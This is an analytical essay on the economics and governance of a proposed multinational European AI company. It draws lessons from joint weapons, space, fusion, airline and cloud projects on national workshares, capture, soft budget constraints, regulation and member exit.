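Most of the evidence comes from joint weapons programmes. *The case for markets in defence* (2023), from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, describes what happens when several countries build a combat aircraft. Each partner wants advanced work on the airframe, engine and electronics, as well as its own flight-test centre and final assembly line, so the partners lose much of the benefit of producing in large numbers. *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* (Heuninckx, 2008) cites a French estimate that two countries ordering equal quantities together should pay 9% less per unit, and three countries 14% less. It also reports that producing a partner's weapon at home has added as much as 34% to the cost of some equipment.

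Fair return can also send work to a weaker supplier. Britain, Germany and Italy developed the Tornado, a fighter with wings that swing back at high speed. The German government insisted that German firms develop the central section containing the wing mechanism, although British firms knew more about the technology. According to *Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration* (Lorell and Lowell, 1995), a RAND Corporation study, the Germans wanted the work because they lacked experience with it. This was reasonable for Germany, but Britain and Italy helped pay for German firms to learn.

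A supplier with a national quota behind it is also hard to replace. If the project gives the work to a foreign rival, the first supplier's country falls below its share and will demand something else. The supplier therefore has less reason to improve. Four European countries helped to build the American-designed F-16 fighter, but that project avoided the worst of the problem because it had a clear leader. When a Danish firm could not deliver the engine gearbox on time, an American partner took over production.

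Governments can exploit the rule as well. A country that announces a large order receives a large share of the development work, and can cut the order once its engineers have the contracts. Germany joined the Eurofighter programme planning to buy 250 aircraft and took 33% of the development work, then reduced its order to 180 in the 1990s. The partners had to renegotiate production shares. Britain's National Audit Office (2011) called the four-nation arrangements for the aircraft, by then named Typhoon, "complex and inefficient". In *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain*, Matthews and Al-Saadi likewise describe a supply chain that has to satisfy political as well as technical requirements.

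Heuninckx estimates the total cost of fair return at 33% to 100% of what a joint project could otherwise have cost. He worked for OCCAR, an organisation that manages joint European arms programmes, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The range is wide partly because governments apply the rule differently. They can require work to match payments in every phase of a project or only over its whole life, and they can demand an exact match or only a reasonable effort. OCCAR uses the loosest version, which balances work against payments across all its programmes and over many years, so a country can receive little work on one aircraft and more on a later missile.

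Duplication sometimes saves money. Lorell and Lowell cite earlier RAND research on two American aircraft, the B-52 bomber and the F-100 fighter, each built in two factories. In both cases the second factory had lower overheads and the programme saved money. But the American government chose the factories and did not have to give every partner a share of every component.

### The square-root rule

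Defence economists often summarise these costs with a rule of thumb associated with the British economist Keith Hartley. If one country could develop a weapon for D, a project with n partners costs about D√n in total, and each partner pays about D/√n.

| Partners | Total cost compared with a national project | Each partner's bill compared with a national project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
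| 2 | 1.4 | 71% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 7 | 2.6 | 38% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 22% |

Under this rule, each new partner reduces the others' bills but makes the project more wasteful. This waste hurts a company in a race more than a government that only wants a cheaper aircraft. If each of n members contributes the budget of one national laboratory, the joint company achieves only as much as a single laboratory with √n times that budget. Four members would match one laboratory with twice the budget. To match a rival that spends ten times as much as one member, the company would need a hundred members.

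The rule has weak support. Heuninckx presents it as a reasonable estimate from empirical studies and cites a 1980 RAND report by Mark Lorell. But in 1995 Lorell and Julia Lowell wrote that a popular version of the rule, which concerned unit costs, had "no basis in empirical analysis". Heuninckx adds that each partner usually pays 70% to 75% of the cost of a similar national programme. That agrees with the rule for two partners, but for four the rule predicts 50%.

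Better evidence is hard to find because nobody builds the same aircraft both alone and with partners. In large European programmes, governments often did not know what their partners were spending, so they could not calculate the total. Lorell and Lowell compare French aircraft programmes between 1965 and 1970. Costs rose by no more than about 33% on the national programmes, and by 17%, 37%, 37% and 309% on four joint ones. The 309% overrun was on the Jaguar, an Anglo-French attack aircraft. Without the Jaguar, the difference is small. French officials also admitted that they had made no detailed cost studies before most of the joint projects, so the first estimates were probably too low.

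Other research suggests that adding partners does not always make a project worse. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that projects with more partners took longer to develop, though they had few cases. Heuninckx argues that joint programmes, once begun, run over budget and behind schedule about as often as national ones, and that technical difficulty explains more of the variation than collaboration does.

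These findings can both be true. An overrun is the difference between the final cost and the first estimate, so a project may finish on budget if its partners included four assembly lines in that estimate. Founders of an AI company should therefore test their budget against the square-root rule but not use it as a forecast. Even under this pessimistic rule, each of seven members would pay 38% of the cost of working alone.

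### Europe's first rocket and its successor

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) assigned each stage of its rocket to a different country. Britain had cancelled its Blue Streak ballistic missile in 1960 and wanted partners to help turn it into a satellite launcher. Under a convention signed in 1962, Blue Streak became the first stage of the Europa rocket. France built the second stage, Germany the third and Italy the test satellite, while Belgium and the Netherlands supplied guidance and radio equipment on the ground. Each government dealt with its own firms, and ELDO's secretariat had little authority over them. By 1966 the estimated cost had more than doubled from about £70 million, and Britain negotiated its share of the payments down from 39% to 27%.

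Blue Streak was nearly finished when the project began, and it flew well from 1964. The French stage failed on both flights in 1967, and the German stage failed in 1968 and 1969. In 1970 all three stages worked, but the cover over the satellite did not come off, and its weight kept the satellite from reaching orbit. The last Europa broke up in November 1971 after its guidance computer failed. Investigators criticised the electrical connections in the third stage and a management structure in which nobody controlled the whole rocket. The governments cancelled the programme in 1973 without having put a satellite into orbit.

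Rockets often failed in the 1960s, whoever built them, but it is still useful to compare Europa with its successor, Ariane. Many of the same countries took part in Ariane and again divided the work among themselves. This time France paid about 60% of the cost, and its space agency managed the project and had authority over the design. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979. National workshares therefore cannot fully explain Europa's failure. The lack of a single design authority is a more likely cause.

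The European Space Agency (ESA), which replaced ELDO and a sister research organisation in 1975, made fair return a formal rule. Each member's return coefficient is its share of contracts, weighted by their technological interest, divided by its share of the payments. A country that pays 10% and receives 9% of the weighted contracts has a coefficient of 0.9. ESA's convention set a minimum of 0.8, and the members later raised it above 0.9, which left the agency less freedom to choose the best bid.

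ESA has recently experimented with reversing the order, letting firms compete first and having governments adjust their payments to the result. Its director general, Josef Aschbacher, promotes this approach as "fair contribution". In July 2025 ESA shortlisted five young rocket companies for its European Launcher Challenge, and in November governments pledged about €900 million, most of it from the companies' home countries. Firms have to win on merit, but ESA doesn't know its budget until the competition is over, and a winner's government may decline to pay. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, went further in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, recommending that ESA phase out geographic return.

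A strong argument for fair return is that ESA's members keep paying. At the same meeting in November 2025, they pledged a record €22.1 billion, up from €16.9 billion three years earlier. Some of the increase came from fear of Russia and doubts about the United States, but small countries have supported the agency for half a century, and the contracts they receive are an important reason.

### The A400M's engine

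Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Turkey ordered 180 A400M military transport aircraft from Airbus in May 2003, through OCCAR, for a fixed price of about €20 billion. The contract was meant to be commercial, with Airbus free to choose its suppliers. Airbus preferred an engine offer from Pratt & Whitney Canada that was, according to press reports, about a fifth cheaper than the European one. European governments objected, and the order went to a new consortium of British, French, German and Spanish manufacturers.

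The consortium had to develop the most powerful turboprop engine in the West. The German partner was responsible for the engine's control software, which did not at first meet civil certification standards. The aircraft first flew in December 2009, nearly two years late, and the French air force received the first one in August 2013, almost four years late. In 2010 the governments agreed to pay €2 billion more and to advance another €1.5 billion against future exports. They also reduced the order to 170 aircraft. Airbus still had to absorb most of the losses, which eventually exceeded €8 billion.

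Tom Enders, by then chief executive of Airbus, said in 2016 that the company had made a serious mistake by letting political leaders talk it into using an engine from an inexperienced consortium. Airbus had also accepted financial responsibility for the engine. Enders had an interest in blaming politicians, and the engine was only one of several causes of the aircraft's problems. The governments had asked for a very demanding aircraft, and Airbus had agreed to develop it at a fixed price. But the governments chose an important supplier and left the company with most of the risk. An AI company would be in the same position if a member state insisted that it train its models on a new domestic chip and then held the director responsible when training ran late.

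### ITER's parts

ITER's seven members are building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The European Union covers about 45% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States cover about 9% each. The members provide about 90% of this in kind, delivering magnets, pumps and pieces of the reactor instead of money. All of them wanted to learn how to make the difficult parts. Six of the seven therefore produced superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, and South Korea and the European Union split the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel.

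The system protects a member's industry but makes changes difficult. The members agreed on a fixed credit for each part, whatever it costs to make. If the designers improve one part in a way that makes an adjacent part more expensive, the member responsible for the adjacent part receives no extra credit and has good reason to resist. For years the central organisation had little money of its own to settle such disputes. It got a reserve fund and a stronger director-general only in 2015.

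Parts from different countries also have to fit. The edges of the first vessel sections did not match closely enough for welding, and in early 2022 the French nuclear regulator withheld permission to continue the assembly. Engineers had to lift one section out of the reactor pit for repair in 2023. In 2006 the planners expected the reactor to start in 2016 and to cost about €5 billion to build. The plan presented in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034 and added about €5 billion to the cost, which most estimates already put at around €20 billion. Nobody knows the exact total, because members do not have to publish what their parts cost.

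A first reactor of this size would have been late under any arrangement, and the pandemic delayed it further. The members have also achieved something they could not have afforded separately. Each of the smaller contributors pays a small part of the cost but receives all the results.

The computing time promised to EFAI is also an in-kind contribution, and it would be similarly hard to value. Finland's LUMI supercomputer uses AMD chips, while Italy's Leonardo and Germany's JUPITER use different generations of Nvidia chips. An hour on an Nvidia H100 provides about three times as much training arithmetic as an hour on the older A100. If the agreement counts only hours, a member can keep its promise with its oldest machines. The founders could prevent this by counting the arithmetic performed or by crediting each hour at its market price.

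### Which AI tasks can members divide?

An AI company could share out a good deal of its work, but the largest single expense is the hardest to divide.

| Task | Can members divide it? | What they still need in common |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning text | Yes, by language | Rules on quality and copyright |
| Expert labelling | Yes, by subject | Instructions for the experts |
| Evaluation | Yes, by language or type of risk | Comparable tests |
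| Practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Largely; each site can run a copy of the model | The latest weights and a central training step |
| Local versions | Yes | A base model that does not change too often |
| Serving users | Yes | One product and one interface |
| A large pre-training run | With difficulty | One design, one body of code and one team |

Expert labelling is a good candidate for work done within each member state. Abecassis and colleagues point out that most training text is already public, but the answers and corrections that specialists write are expensive and usually belong to private firms. Polish doctors and Dutch engineers could write these in their own countries, and the company could check samples and stop paying for poor work. Evaluation may even improve if a team in another country does it, since that team has less reason to overlook the model's faults.

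Pre-training is different because all the chips adjust the same weights. They have to combine their adjustments after each step before starting the next. For a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, this means exchanging about 200 gigabytes, which would take 16 seconds over a link carrying 100 gigabits per second. If the calculation in each step takes ten seconds, chips in two countries joined by such a link would spend more time waiting for the exchange than calculating.

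Engineers have found ways to reduce the waiting. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before they combine their results. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents. The members could perhaps use such methods to split one training run across several countries. The team would still need the authority to choose a single design and remove a slow site from the run, and a national quota makes that difficult.

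The best example of a large international collaboration on a model is BLOOM, which more than a thousand volunteer researchers produced in 2022. They divided the data work by language and collected text in 46 languages. But the final training run took place on a single French supercomputer, where a small group of engineers supervised 384 chips for about three and a half months. The project shows that many people can contribute to a model that is trained in one place. It does not show that this method produces competitive products, since BLOOM was weaker than the leading commercial models of its time. Its contributors were also volunteers, whereas the finance ministries of member states would ask what they received in return for their money.

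OpenEuroLLM resembles the proposed company more closely because it has public money and formal partners, about 20 including research institutes and computing centres. The project began in February 2025 with a three-year budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the European Union. It obtains most of its computing time separately. If the budget were divided equally, each partner would receive about €620,000 a year, enough for a small research group.

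By the end of 2025, OpenEuroLLM had produced mainly data, evaluation tools and small reference models with about two billion weights or fewer. These are useful to researchers, and training many small models is a sensible way to compare methods before an expensive training run, but they were not products that could compete with ChatGPT. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion weights. The comparison favours the Swiss, who had started more than a year earlier and could use one of Europe's largest computers. OpenEuroLLM's funding runs until early 2028, so it is too early to call the project a failure. Its results so far are what one would expect from a group that can easily divide up work on data and experiments but finds it harder to build a large model together.

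### National quotas or visible gains

Tan and colleagues advise against permanent national quotas, and that advice makes sense for AI. A country that is good at preparing training text today may be less useful in two years, when other methods need different skills. A fixed share of the work would keep its institute in the project anyway, much as the A400M's governments protected their engine makers.

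A quota as strict as ESA's would also make a concentrated laboratory nearly impossible. Suppose seven members pay equally, and each must receive at least 90% of its share in contracts and salaries. The six that do not host the laboratory would be entitled to at least 77% of the spending, which leaves at most 23% for the host country. Buying American chips would not help meet the quotas, because that money goes to no member. The governments would be arguing over salaries, buildings and electricity, most of which are needed where the laboratory is.

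But founders who reject quotas still have to explain to six parliaments why they are paying for a laboratory in a seventh country. "A better model for everyone" is a weak answer if citizens can already use a good American model. The national entities that Tan and colleagues propose would at least give each country an institution of its own. Whether that is enough depends on who pays for them. If each government funds its own entity separately, the local jobs don't justify its contribution to the common laboratory.

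CERN, the European physics laboratory, has a milder rule that an AI company could copy. It normally awards a supply contract to the lowest bidder that meets its requirements. If that bidder comes from a country that already receives plenty of work, a firm from an under-represented member whose offer is within 20% of the lowest may take the contract by matching the lowest price. CERN therefore pays no more than it otherwise would. The rule would work for data centres, data labelling and software services, but not for deciding who leads the research team, because laboratories cannot choose a chief scientist on price.

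The founders could therefore collect money for the common training run without promising any country work in return, and apply a rule like CERN's to the tasks that members can divide. They could measure the balance over five years, so that nobody has to invent work for a country in a particular quarter. Members that do not host the laboratory could receive guaranteed computing time for their hospitals and universities, and places on the research team for engineers who later return home. Voters can see these benefits, and the company does not have to use a bad supplier to provide them. They may still be too small for a government that wants a factory to open before the next election. If enough founders feel that way, a modest quota that expires after the first few years would cost less than losing their contributions.

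## Who could bend the company to their own ends?

Capture means steering a public body towards the private aims of one owner, supplier or interest group. It is harder to see than an open political demand. A government that wants a factory before the next election usually says so, and the other members can refuse or ask for something in return, whereas capture usually happens through small decisions that each have a respectable justification.

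### Who would have the chance

The country that hosts the laboratory gains influence whatever its share of the votes. The laboratory depends on it for building permits, electricity and visas, and its officials may hear about problems informally before the other governments read about them in the quarterly report. If the director also comes from the host country, the other governments depend on that director's account of events. Comsat had this sort of advantage at Intelsat, where it managed the satellites and held most of the votes.

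A national champion would be both a partner and a competitor. If Mistral joined the company that Tan and colleagues propose, it would know the plans for the common model months before customers did. It would gain most if that model were good enough to build on but too weak to compete with Mistral's own products. It could therefore argue that the joint company should stay out of profitable markets to avoid crowding out private firms, a danger that Tan and colleagues take seriously. But excluding national champions would deprive the company of some of Europe's most experienced engineers.

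Suppliers could gain power over the company without a seat on the board by making it hard to switch to a competitor. Engineers have to rewrite part of their training software to move to another maker's chips, and a cloud firm can offer cheap computing at first and charge heavily for moving the data out later. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to the EU's security research institute, EUISS (2025). The German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung warns of "handover blindness", in which developers train models on European public supercomputers and then pass them to American cloud firms to run, so that the public pays for the training while the cloud firms keep the customers. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), in *European Public AI*, similarly warn that public money could subsidise proprietary systems and deepen the dependence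 it was supposed to reduce.

Politicians can use the company to provide jobs at other countries' expense. If seven members share costs equally, a €10 million office in one minister's region costs her own treasury only about €1.4 million. She has reason to ask for the office even if it is worth only €2 million to her government. The other six ministers have the same incentive.

The company's managers may lobby more effectively than anyone else. They would have staff and suppliers in every member state, and they could approach ministers who had defended the spending in parliament and didn't want the company to fail. They might ask for exclusive public contracts or for rules that hinder competitors. When Kenya sold part of its national airline in 1996, the deal banned charter flights from Nairobi airport for at least five years, according to a 1999 OECD paper on African aviation. In 1998 a new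 airline received a licence for routes that Kenya Airways had given up, and Kenya Airways tried to have the licence revoked.

### Why a failing project may keep its money

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed in the 1970s that state firms in socialist Hungary could lose money for years without closing. The state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief, easy loans or permission to raise prices. Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint" because the firm has an official spending limit but expects somebody to lift it. The expectation does harm even before any rescue, because managers who count on more money have less reason to cut costs or stop a failing project. Seabright found that politicians are slow to close such projects, so managers have good reason to expect more money.

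Each rescue can be sensible by itself. In 1995 the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained why with a model that works roughly like this. A company spends €100 million on a training run that goes wrong. Another €100 million would repair it and produce a model worth €150 million. The first €100 million can't be recovered, so the owners gain €50 million by paying for the repair. But the whole project costs €200 million and returns €150 million, so they would have refused it at the start had they known. A director who suspects trouble but wants to run a large project can start it anyway, confident that the owners will pay later.

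Several owners may be more willing than a single owner to rescue a failing project. Suppose a rescue costs €100 million and achieves nothing, but a government that votes for closure suffers political damage it would pay €20 million to avoid. A single owner would close the project. Seven owners splitting the cost equally would pay about €14 million each, so each would prefer the rescue.

The opposite happens if one owner has to pay for a rescue that benefits everybody. If the owners decide separately and nobody is the obvious one to pay, each hopes that another will. In the standard model of this situation, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann's "volunteer's dilemma", the chance that nobody pays is (c/v)^(n/(n − 1)), where c is the cost of the rescue, v its value to each owner and n the number of owners. With a cost of €100 million and a value of €150 million to each owner, a single owner always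 pays. Two owners fail to act 44% of the time and seven owners 62% of the time, although the rescue is worth far more to them together than it costs.

Much therefore depends on whether the founding agreement already divides the cost of a rescue. An automatic formula protects bad projects as well as good ones, but without one a good project may fail while its owners wait for one another to pay. Dewatripont and Maskin saw some benefit in having no formula, since managers who cannot count on more money are less likely to start a bad project.

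### Air Afrique's eleven governments

Air Afrique suffered from both problems. Eleven French-speaking African states founded the airline by treaty in March 1961 and held 66% of its capital, while a French airline's subsidiary held the rest. Each state gave the airline exclusive rights to most of the country's international traffic, and for decades the governments protected it from competitors.

The member states also treated Air Afrique as their own. By the late 1990s it had 32 directors, compared with 15 at General Motors, and nationality counted alongside ability in appointments. Every government wanted a direct link with Europe, so aircraft made several stops on routes where a hub at Abidjan or Dakar would have been cheaper. Air Afrique began non-stop flights from Paris to Abidjan and Dakar in June 1999, years after European competitors had started flying non-stop to the main cities. The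 OECD also blames weak supervision for the managers' preference for large, modern jets over the small turboprops that suited regional routes.

The governments also expected Air Afrique to fly unprofitable routes between their capitals but did not compensate it adequately. The Taipei Times (2001) describes free seats for governments that never paid and business-class seats reserved for ministers' girlfriends. A retired technician told the newspaper that any employee with an Air Afrique name tag could send tonnes of cargo free, which left less room for paying passengers' luggage.

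In 1989 the members turned to France for help, and Yves Roland-Billecart, who had headed the French development bank but had no airline experience, took over. Between 1991 and 1993 Air Afrique took delivery of four Airbus A310s, although it had very little cash, and financed them over 12 years instead of the usual 20. The region's currency, the CFA franc, lost half its value against the French franc in January 1994, which roughly doubled the cost of foreign debt in local money. In 1996 the airline lost $35 million on revenues of $398 million. The board refused to approve the annual report that September, and Roland-Billecart resigned.

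His successor, Sir Harry Tirvengadum, came from Air Mauritius through an international recruitment firm. He froze hiring and introduced tight cost controls, but creditors seized four jets in July 1998. The airline then needed its owners to contribute to a new company that would buy its aircraft and lease them back. The regional air-traffic agency set aside its 64.5% share of the money, but only five of the eleven governments set aside theirs. Tirvengadum resigned in January 1999, officially because of his health, though insiders blamed the shareholders' lack of support.

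By then Air France owned 11.84% of the airline, according to FlightGlobal, and was competing increasingly aggressively with it in West Africa. Warburton reported for FlightGlobal that when Air Afrique's debts had reached about $237 million, the presidents of Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal travelled to Paris to ask Air France for help. Air France offered up to €19 million for a relaunch, but the offer did not lead to one. Air Afrique stopped flying in January 2002 and went bankrupt on 7 February with debts of around €510 million. The chairman of the board, who was Chad's transport minister, told FlightGlobal's Mackenzie that all eleven states had agreed. South Africa's Mail & Guardian reported that few heads of state had attended the many summits on the airline's future.

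Air Afrique's collapse had causes other than multinational ownership. Swissair and Sabena also collapsed in the months after the attacks of September 2001. Nigeria Airways and Ghana Airways, each owned by a single state, followed Air Afrique in 2003 and 2004. Amankwah-Amoah (2014), in *Against all odds! Why the 'three darlings' failed?*, blames state support for all three failures, because subsidies and privileges let managers postpone reform. But Ethiopian Airlines was also state-owned and had made a profit in each of the 14 years before the OECD's paper. Having several owners probably explains Air Afrique's roundabout routes, oversized board and stalled rescue better than it explains the whole collapse.

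### Gaia-X, the "Airbus of the cloud"

The German and French economy ministers, Peter Altmaier and Bruno Le Maire, launched Gaia-X in June 2020 to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers. Some people called it an "Airbus of the cloud", according to *Full steam ahead towards a true multi-cloud offering*, in which the French cloud provider Scaleway explains why it left. The 22 founding members wanted different things. France contributed three cloud providers, while Germany's members included BMW, Volkswagen and Deutsche Bank, which mostly bought their cloud services from outside Europe.

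In March 2021 Gaia-X announced another 212 members. Germany's trade agency GTAI counted 92% of them as European, but they also included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Palantir from the United States, and Huawei and Alibaba from China. These firms could take part in the committees that drafted the technical rules, but they could not sit on the board. Scaleway's chief executive, Yann Lechelle, says he once had to use his veto to defend that restriction.

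Lechelle alleged that the restriction did little good. In his account, the large foreign providers flooded the committees with more proposals and comments than smaller members could keep up with. Scaleway, which had about 400 employees, faced about 100 meetings a month. After the June 2021 board election, OVH was the only cloud provider still on the board, and three trade associations with non-European members had gained seats. Scaleway announced its departure that November, as the annual summit opened with Huawei and Alibaba among the sponsors (Techzine's *Scaleway, a founder of Gaia-X, says they are leaving the project* records other members' complaints about this).

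There was also trouble among the Europeans. Techzine's *Infighting threatens the future of Europe’s Gaia-X Project* reports that more than a dozen officials from industry and government told Politico that infighting was holding the project back. One called it a "mess". Data Center Dynamics' *EU's Gaia-X initiative suffering chaos and infighting* cites Politico's report that a French board member had taken control of communications with governments from the chief executive.

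Lechelle was not neutral, since Scaleway had lost its board seat and was promoting its own multi-cloud product. But Francesco Bonfiglio, Gaia-X's chief executive at the time, supports part of his account. In an interview in AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, Bonfiglio defends open membership as necessary under competition law and says the mistake was to let "external and internal lobbies" remove or dilute the requirements. Their agreement about lobbying is fairly persuasive because they disagree about who should have joined.

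Lobbyists did not necessarily prevent a European cloud. Gaia-X was an association that wrote rules, and Bonfiglio admits that its members never shared a clear idea of its purpose. European providers were already losing market share before the foreign firms joined. According to figures Scaleway cites, their share of the European market fell from 27% in 2017 to under 16% in 2021.

Gaia-X still exists and has over 300 members. It has no data centre and sells no cloud services (Soldavini, *Europe’s big bet on the cloud remains without a data centre*). It offers a framework of rules for sharing data, and a network of "clearing houses" in Europe and Japan that verify who participants are and whether they comply. Its chief executive at the time, Ulrich Ahle, said that only providers headquartered in Europe could offer the highest level of sovereignty (Channel Dive, *Gaia-X warns US hyperscalers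 about selling sovereignty*), so the foreign members did not get everything they might have wanted. *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2026) describes the result as a hybrid that still pursues sovereignty, but in a broad sense and through "compliance by design".

Gaia-X has lowered its ambitions twice. It replaced the federated cloud with a common framework for exchanging data, and in November 2026, with a new chief executive and the EU's recovery money spent, it decided to concentrate on applying its technology to AI agents, according to El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026). Its summit in Vienna that month still drew 400 participants from more than 30 countries (Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026)). A public AI company could also replace each goal it missed with an easier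 one.

A company that trains its own model would be less vulnerable than Gaia-X to being overwhelmed with comments, because one team would make most of the technical decisions. The risk would be greater in any committee that defined a "trustworthy" model or wrote the specifications for buying computing time, because large suppliers can afford to send a specialist to every meeting.

### The Commission as partner and supervisor

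The AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to supervise general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers. It does this work through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission's digital department and not an independent agency. The AI Office also published the Expert Forum's findings, so it both promotes and supervises European models.

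The Commission is EFAI's partner and also enforces EU limits on subsidies. Its rules normally allow a government to rescue a struggling firm only once in ten years. This is a useful outside check on soft budgets, but a slow one. Italy lent its airline Alitalia €900 million in 2017, and the Commission ruled the loans illegal only in September 2021, a month before the airline stopped flying. With EFAI, the Commission might have to rule on public support for a project it had helped to launch.

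The Act does not cover models made and used solely for scientific research, so supervision might begin only when EFAI released a model. A panel of independent scientists can then warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine but cannot impose one that the Commission never proposed. National authorities mostly supervise the products that firms build with AI. The Act requires them to be impartial, but in the founding countries they belong to states that own part of the laboratory.

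A fine might not have much effect anyway. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For EFAI, €15 million would be almost a tenth of the private partners' annual contribution, and the member governments would probably have to replace the money.

American evidence suggests that regulators treat public bodies more gently. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that public operators broke US clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to receive a penalty. However, the Commission regularly takes member states to court, and American developers would complain if it punished them for something it had excused at EFAI. This pressure would work better on visible decisions, such as fines, than on quiet ones, such as whether to ask for a document.

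Governments have separated these roles before. In 1974 the US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. EU telecoms law requires states that own a network operator to keep regulation structurally separate from ownership. Creating an independent agency for AI models would require amending the AI Act, which could take years. In the meantime, the European Commission could promise to publish the scientific panel's opinion on every model that EU money helped build.

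### Which protections have worked

Publishing accounts works best when readers can check them against what they see for themselves. The economists Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that local officials and politicians in Uganda captured about 80% of a government grant to schools in 1995, but less than 20% by 2001, after the government had newspapers print the amounts it sent to each district. Other reforms in the same years probably helped. Parents and teachers could tell whether the money had arrived, but few outsiders can judge whether a €100 million training run was worthwhile. An AI company should therefore publish how much money and computing time each project used and what it achieved.

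Outside auditors are useful only if the managers cannot replace them at will. 1MDB, an investment company owned by Malaysia's government, parted with two audit firms over disputed accounts before a third signed the accounts for 2013. American prosecutors later alleged that officials and their associates had stolen more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB. In a joint company, dismissing the auditor could require a qualified majority of the owners and a published explanation.

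The best case for independent directors in the OECD's paper is Kenya Airways, which had 17 years of accumulated losses. In 1993 the government replaced the whole board and made Philip Ndegwa, a former central bank governor, chairman. He brought in new managers, who reorganised the routes and the fleet. Three years later the Dutch airline KLM bought 26% of the company, and profits rose by 41% in 1998. This isn't a clean test of independent directors, because the government also took over old debts and the charter ban kept some competitors away. Ndegwa also had direct access to the top of the government, which wanted the reform to succeed. Tirvengadum had similar skills at Air Afrique but lacked that support. The trade associations on the Gaia-X board show that a rule on independence has to cover who funds a director's organisation as well as where it is headquartered.

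Competition helped Kenya get a good price. Kenya negotiated with two possible partners, and KLM paid $26 million, three times the book value of the shares. But a tender does not guarantee competition. The European Court of Auditors found in 2023 that the proportion of EU public tenders with only one bidder had risen from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021. Governments can also overrule the result, as they did with the A400M's engine. The founders could require any government that insists on a more expensive supplier to publicly pay the difference itself.

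Tan and colleagues recommend milestones with a planned closure, which have worked when the funder was willing to act on them. In 2006 NASA agreed to pay two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, in stages to develop cargo spacecraft. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised, so NASA ended its agreement with the company in 2007, after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and gave the remaining money to another company. Zambia closed its loss-making national airline in the 1990s, and by the time of the OECD's paper four private airlines were flying without subsidies.

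Both funders had alternatives, and neither needed the consent of six other governments. The owners of a joint AI company could make closure easier by agreeing that their payments would stop if its newest model did no better than the best free one on a set of chosen tasks, unless a qualified majority voted to continue. The members would have to choose those tasks before the company had a model to defend, and keep its managers from changing them later.

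## What happens when a member leaves or backs its own lab instead?

A government that has lost faith in a joint AI company can change course without persuading the other owners to close it. In each annual budget, it can commit fully again, leave, or keep paying its share while putting its best researchers and newest chips into a laboratory at home. The other members would find this last option hard to prove. An agreement can specify how much money and how many GPU-hours each country owes, but it can hardly oblige a country to send its most talented people. The temptation is considerable, because a minister does not have to share the credit for a national laboratory.

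### What a member gains by staying

Suppose that a member pays €250 million a year and receives a frontier model some months before anyone can download an equally good one. Each month of that lead is worth €40 million a year to the country. Membership also brings benefits worth €50 million that no download can provide, such as a say in what the company trains next. If the best open-weight model is g months behind the frontier, the member's net gain from staying, in millions of euros a year, is

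40g + 50 − 250, which is the same as 40g − 200.

| How far the best free model lags | Value of the lead | Net gain from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | €480 million | €280 million |
| 6 months | €240 million | €40 million |
| 5 months | €200 million | 0 |
| 3 months | €120 million | −€80 million |

The figures are invented, but they show how a company can lose a member without getting worse at anything. They also favor the company, because they are based on its model being at the frontier. If its model were two months behind the frontier, the member would break even only when the free models were seven months behind it.

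Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Two members with identical needs could disagree about leaving if only one of them was willing to use the Chinese model. In the example, a government willing to use it would lose €80 million a year by staying, while one that trusted only the American model would gain €40 million.

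The gap may narrow further. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that found open models gaining ground on cost, capability and adoption. But the gap will stay at three months or less only if foreign developers keep publishing their best work. If they stopped, a country that had left the company might wait years to rejoin such a project, so a member's payments partly buy insurance against that risk.

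### Why a national laboratory gives bargaining power

A member can profit from an alternative it never uses. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that, in simple cases, gives each side what it could get without a deal plus half of the extra value the deal creates. If a joint company is worth €1,000 million a year to its two members, and each could get €200 million from its own laboratory, the deal creates €600 million of extra value. Each member then gets €200 million plus half of that extra value, or €500 million.

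Now one member improves its national laboratory until it is worth €400 million. The extra value falls to €400 million, and that member receives 400 + 200 = €600 million while its partner's share drops to €400 million. The member has gained €100 million without improving the joint company. If the improvement cost €80 million, it was worth buying for its effect on the negotiations alone. However, the partner has the same incentive. Once both have spent €80 million, each again receives €500 million, and both have paid for laboratory improvements they don't need.

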